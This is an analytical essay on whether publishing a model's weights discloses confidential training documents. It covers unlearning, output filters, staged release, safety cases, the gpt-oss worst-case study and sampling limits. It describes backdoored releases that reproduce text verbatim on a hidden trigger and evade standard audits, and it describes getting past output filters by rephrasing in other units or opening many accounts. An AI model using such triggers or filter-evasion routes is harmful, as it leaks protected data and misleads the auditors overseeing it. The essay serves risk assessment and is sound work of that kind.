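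An unlearning method that survives rounding may still fail when someone trains the model further. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts from pre-training, for every method it tested that left the model's other abilities intact. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, restored almost all of the lost performance by training on unrelated data. Rephrasing a question or adding five examples to the prompt sometimes raised accuracy more than tenfold without any training. Together with Liu and colleagues' recovery of memorized books, these results suggest that unlearning often hides information without removing it.

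The contractor has little reason to take this risk, since retraining without the supplier's sheets is quick and cheap. Unlearning is more tempting for a developer whose pre-training took months. But if the developer has already published the original weights, releasing an unlearned version could make matters worse, since a recipient could compare the two files for clues about what the developer wanted to remove.

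A dishonest developer could also fake success. Che and colleagues built releases of billion-weight models that reproduced a text word for word in response to a single prompt containing a reserved trigger. Standard audits, which measure how well a model predicts the text in its normal context, found nothing wrong. The method requires control over the training run, which the contractor has.

### Filters and access

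An output filter is a separate program that checks a model's answers before the user sees them. A hosted service can run every answer through it. Someone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter, and Casper and colleagues call disabling such safeguards trivial. Publishing the filter with the weights would help only if recipients chose to use it.

Even on a hosted service, a filter that blocks "187 °C" may let through the same temperature in Fahrenheit, or a "yes" when a user asks whether it is above 185 °C. Query limits do little to protect a short figure, and a determined user can open many accounts. Hosting still lets the contractor check who its customers are and correct or withdraw a faulty model. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI was able to withdraw a faulty update to GPT-4o in 2025, but can't recall its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading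 more than 3 million times a month.

The contractor could also give the weights only to a few vetted recipients. These recipients could run unlimited extraction attempts in private, so vetting works best if the contractor chooses only people already entitled to see the supplier's sheets, who would then recover nothing they weren't allowed to know. The remaining danger is that one of them leaks the weights. If each of 20 recipients has an independent 1% chance of doing so in any year, the chance of at least one leak within three years is about 45%.

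In a staged release, the developer starts with hosted access or a small group of recipients and widens access if no serious problem appears. This gives the contractor time to find leaks while it can still limit the damage. But a year of hosted use without serious problems is weak evidence that publication would be safe, because hosted users can't subtract the base model's weights or fine-tune the model to bring back hidden text. Before publishing, the contractor would need testers who hold the actual weights and try both methods.

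## Should a safety case treat weight release as disclosure?

Even if those testers recover nothing, the contractor has to decide whether their failure justifies publishing the model. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation make decisions like this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In a safety case for this release, the contractor has to say whether publishing the weights counts as disclosing all 2,000 documents or only the parts that someone can recover.

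### How a safety case works

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope describes the system and the conditions of its use. The objectives define "safe enough". The arguments are claims that together imply the objectives, and the evidence supports each claim.

In one illustration, a developer offers a model to anyone with a free account. The objective is to keep the yearly chance that the model causes an event killing 1,000 or more people below one in 10 million. The developer argues that the model is too weak to cause such an event, breaks that argument into claims about particular dangerous abilities, and supports the claims with test results and outside testers' reports. Unlike a checklist, which would show only that the developer ran the tests, a safety case requires the developer to explain why passing them makes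 the model safe enough. The reviewer starts by assuming that the model is not safe enough.

Critics say safety cases can give false assurance because they are very hard to write adequately or review well. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed using safety cases for advanced AI and described four kinds of argument: the system cannot cause a catastrophe, control measures would prevent one, the system is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have since built templates and sketches for inability and control arguments.

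After publication, the contractor can't argue from control, because it no longer controls the model. An argument from trustworthiness would depend on the model refusing to reveal the curing temperature it has learned, and further training can undo that refusal. The contractor therefore has to argue inability, meaning that a recipient can't get the restricted information out of the weights. It can also make a comparative argument by measuring its model against others. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists this as a separate type of argument.

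### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI combined inability and comparison arguments when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused unsafe requests, which means little when anyone can remove the refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could before its release, and reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

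They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer expert questions, including questions about laboratory protocols in which they had inserted errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions. They compared the results with three open-weight models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold.

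On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. On tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 at hacking, and no model could break into the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to biological risk but wouldn't significantly advance what models could do. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

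Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't give the rival open-weight models in their comparison the same dangerous training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. They also say that further pre-training, for example on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, might have made gpt-oss more dangerous.

OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pre-training, yet the model did as well on biology as its general ability would predict. A contractor that deletes half the copies of a secret from its training data may get just as little protection.

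### What release frameworks ask

Other developers now plan for attackers who retrain their models. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* says that before publishing weights, the company will train the model on dangerous subjects to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. Meta also promises to update its published risk report when it releases the weights of a previously closed model.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company assessed Inkling, which it released in July 2026. The company ran internal tests, hired four outside organizations and fine-tuned a version that complied with harmful requests. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

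*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into three zones. Under the framework, a developer can publish a green model's weights in full, should restrict or stage access to a yellow model, and should suspend the release of a red one. The thresholds are stricter for open-weight models than for hosted ones because the developer can't add safeguards later. Tse and colleagues wrote the framework at Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, and Z.AI. Z.AI released its own GLM-5.3 model in stages, starting with vetted security partners.

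*Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover frontier models. According to Tse and colleagues, the EU's code of practice requires developers of the riskiest open models to evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The contractor's turbine assistant probably falls below that threshold.

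Practice lags behind these documents. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

Neither the OpenAI study nor the Inkling assessment examines whether the developer was allowed to train on its data, or whether a recipient could extract restricted documents from the weights. Tse and colleagues treat training data as a source of dangerous knowledge and unsafe behaviour, not as something another person may have a right to keep secret. Meta's framework concentrates on catastrophic risks from weapons, hacking and loss of control, and none of the EU duties Tse and colleagues list concerns secrecy. A secret recipe for a nerve agent might show up in these assessments as a chemical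 capability, but none of them would flag the supplier's curing temperature.

Outsiders can't easily learn from public records what a model was trained on. Thinking Machines published a separate document on Inkling's training data, but the software developer Willison (2026) found almost nothing of interest in it.

### Marginal risk

Most of these assessments concern marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as how much a release increases risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. NTIA recommends this comparison so that rules don't treat open-weight models more strictly than other systems that pose similar risks.

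Marginal risk and leakage have different baselines. The leakage test shows what the documents contributed to the contractor's model. Marginal risk is what a recipient gains from the model over the best publicly available alternative.

Total scores can hide that gain. Suppose the contractor's model correctly answers 40 of 100 questions about the supplier's sheets, the best public model correctly answers 38, and only 25 of those questions are the same. The totals differ by just 2, but releasing the contractor's model would disclose 15 figures that the public one doesn't. A safety case for secrets therefore has to compare the models question by question.

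A safety case also has to count earlier releases. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open models could each add a small risk and together reach a dangerous level. Secrets can leak in the same way. If the contractor's first model narrows the curing temperature to five values and an updated version narrows it to one, neither release adds much on its own, but together they reveal the temperature.

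### Full disclosure

One possible rule treats publishing weights as disclosing every document used in training. Casper and colleagues don't propose this rule, but most of the case for it rests on their point that nobody can recall, monitor or reliably safeguard a published model. A developer that waits, by contrast, can still publish next year. Extraction methods will also probably improve, and if information stays classified for 75 years, a test of today's methods covers only the start of that period. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws the milder conclusion that irreversibility makes every step before release more important.

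Taken literally, the rule is false for pre-training data. A model with 8 billion weights can hold 3.6 gigabytes, but 15 trillion training tokens at 16 bits each take up 30 terabytes, over 8,000 times as much. Text can't be compressed that far, and no future method can extract what the weights don't hold. The rule is more plausible for the contractor's fine-tuning collection, which would easily fit in the weights.

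Treating weight release as full disclosure would also forbid nearly all open models. Any large collection of web pages probably includes some leaked confidential documents, and the developer has no list of them. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (October 2026) announced the release of a model with 816 billion weights. Under this rule, that release would be a breach if the training data contained a single leaked confidential memo.

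Such a ban would itself harm confidentiality. NTIA notes that open weights let people use a model without sharing their data with anyone, which is a good reason for the contractor to have chosen an open-weight model.

### Only what someone can recover

At the other extreme, a developer could count as disclosed only what someone can show to be recoverable from the weights. Developers already treat dangerous abilities similarly. Thinking Machines says it will choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage. NTIA concluded in 2024 that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. Neither was discussing secrets, and the closest parallel for training text is the recovery test that Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to apply in copyright cases.

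This rule has the advantage that people can test it, and it leaves most open models alone.

But it rewards weak testing. A developer that tries one attack will probably find less than one that tries ten, and so will appear to have disclosed less. It also puts the burden of proof on the supplier, who doesn't know how the contractor trained the model or which documents it used. In Buhl and colleagues' safety cases, by contrast, the developer has to show that a system is safe. By the time the supplier has proof, the weights may be on thousands of computers.

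### A presumption of disclosure

As a compromise, a safety case could presume that publishing the weights discloses any restricted document the developer knows it trained on, unless the developer produces convincing evidence to the contrary. For the rest of the training data, the developer would be responsible only for what someone can recover from the weights.

None of the release frameworks above contains this rule, but it has precedents. The rule applies Buhl and colleagues' starting assumption to one kind of harm. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that decisions about openness should depend on demonstrated safety and contextual risk. Mukherjee and Chang's copyright proposal also puts the burden of proof on developers.

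The presumption suits the contractor's situation because the contractor chose the documents, has the training records, and can cheaply train a comparison model, while the supplier can do none of this alone. A developer that trained on web pages and had no reason to think any particular page was restricted could still publish its weights.

The rule could reward ignorance, because a developer that keeps no records can say that it knew of nothing restricted. To prevent this, the rule should count a document as known if a reasonable search would have found it, and missing records should count against the developer. The rule also sets no standard for how much evidence is enough. The supplier might accept a 1% chance that a competitor recovers its temperature in return for a share of the model's revenue, but a security officer responsible for a Secret engine setting probably wouldn't accept any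 chance of recovery.

### Three hard cases

The rules give different results when a secret is already public, when the model passes on only an ability, and when the law doesn't follow the harm:

| Case | Full disclosure | Only what someone can recover | Presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other public models already give the supplier's figure | Disclosed | Disclosed, unless the test subtracts what other models give | The developer can rebut it by showing that they give the figure |
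| The model diagnoses faults better, but nobody can extract a figure | Disclosed | Not disclosed | The developer may rebut it for the figures, but the ability still passes |
| The model repeats a Secret engine setting that leaked years ago | Disclosed | Disclosed, though it adds little | Disclosed, though it adds little |

The full-disclosure rule leaves out marginal risk. The other two rules can include it, but only if the tester compares the model with what the public already has.

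None of the rules handles derived benefit well. Treating release as full disclosure would block the fault-diagnosis model for the wrong reason, since a competitor would learn none of the documents' contents. The recoverability rule would allow the model's release even if it saved the competitor years of work. A safety case should therefore make a separate claim about what the release would enable recipients to do, much as trade-secret law separates use from disclosure.

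A judgement about harm can't replace a legal one. Another copy of the leaked engine setting may do almost no damage, but the setting is still classified, so the contractor can't publish it. But if the supplier agrees in writing to the release of its temperature, and export controls don't apply, the contractor may publish a model that outputs it to everyone. Buhl and colleagues explicitly exclude legal risks to the developer from their definition of risk to society, so a safety case that follows their plan could be convincing even if the release is illegal.

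### A safety case for the contractor

The contractor's case would adopt the presumption for all 2,000 documents and try to rebut it. Its scope would name the exact weights file and assume that anyone can download it and keep it forever. It would also assume that recipients have the public base model, any earlier version that the contractor released, and perhaps redacted copies of some sheets. It needs four main claims:

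| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor knows which restricted documents the model learned from | List of training files, training logs, a search for copies and summaries | An unlisted email that quotes a sheet |
| A recipient who trains the model further can't recover the secrets | Attacks on the actual weights, with planted figures to check that the attacks work | A recovered secret |
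| The model reveals no more about the documents than one trained without them | The same questions and attacks on both models | A gap too large to be chance |
| The contractor has legal authority to publish | Consent from owners and approval from agencies | A refusal, or a document that nobody asked about |

The model described so far would fail, because 187 °C stands out when the model is compared with the base model. Suppose the contractor therefore trains a more cautious version, with a small adapter and a single pass over the documents.

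To test it, the contractor picks one secret figure from each document and sets aside 300 at random. Testers fine-tune the model on questions and answers about the other 1,700, then ask about the 300. They leave the 300 answers out of the fine-tuning because the model would otherwise repeat what it had just been taught. The test imitates an unusually well-informed attacker, as OpenAI did when it used its best internal methods on gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues would also test other changes a recipient could make, including compressing the model, editing its weights or merging it with another. They recommend retesting whenever the training data change.

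The testers do the same to the comparison model. If both models give a figure equally often, it probably came from public knowledge or from the 1,700 answers used in the attack, and the testers don't count it as recovered. If the attack also misses invented figures that the contractor planted in the training documents, the testers can't tell whether the model is safe or the attack is weak.

Derived benefit needs its own test, which could follow the design of OpenAI's study. PhD biologists wrote up laboratory procedures they had used themselves that weren't available online. They then described what would happen if someone got a step wrong and asked the models to find the mistake. The final set had 52 procedures with three questions each. The contractor's engineers could write similar questions about turbine faults that the 2,000 documents don't cover. If the contractor's model scores 75%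 and the comparison model 60%, publishing the weights gives every competitor that 15-point gain, even if no one extracts a figure from them.

### The limits of a sample

Suppose the testers recover none of the 300 secrets. If a share *p* of all the secrets were recoverable, the chance of missing them in every one of 300 random draws would be (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. Setting this chance at 5% gives

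$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

So the contractor can say with 95% confidence that at most about 20 of the 2,000 secrets, or 1%, are recoverable. If more than 20 were, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them over 95% of the time. A more exact calculation, which accounts for the sample being 15% of the collection, lowers the limit to 18.

That result is weaker than "we found nothing" suggests. To be 95% confident that none of the 2,000 secrets is recoverable, the testers would have to try 1,900 of them. Since most of the work is automatic, they might as well try them all. They could divide the secrets into seven groups and test each group with an attack trained on the other six.

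The 1% of secrets that remain would number 20 if each document contains one secret, or 100 if each contains five. Sampling also treats all secrets alike, so those that remain could all be trivial part numbers, or one could be the name of a secret programme. The contractor should therefore test its most valuable secrets individually and sample only the rest.

The 1% limit also applies only to the methods that the testers tried. Word-for-word extraction found only 18% of the memorized text of *The Da Vinci Code*. If the contractor's attack found the same share of the secrets stored in the weights, the limit on stored secrets would be about 5.5%, or 110 of the 2,000. Testing the whole collection would remove the sampling error, but the attack would still miss some secrets. Nobody can calculate the odds that someone will invent a better attack in 2029.

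Under the full-disclosure rule, these results would make no difference. Under the recoverability rule, the contractor could publish, because nobody has recovered anything. Under the presumption, someone has to decide whether it is acceptable to expose up to 20 recoverable secrets, plus an unknown number that better methods might recover. The supplier could reasonably accept this for ordinary trade secrets. For the 50 documents marked Secret, the presumption would almost certainly stand, and the contractor would have to train without them.

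These tests can't establish the contractor's legal authority to publish the weights. It needs the supplier's written consent for the trade secrets, and approval from the Commerce or State Department wherever the rules require it for exporting the technical data. If it wants to keep the classified documents in the training set, an official with the power to declassify them has to agree to the release. The test results may help persuade the supplier and officials, but if any of them refuses, the contractor can't publish this version.
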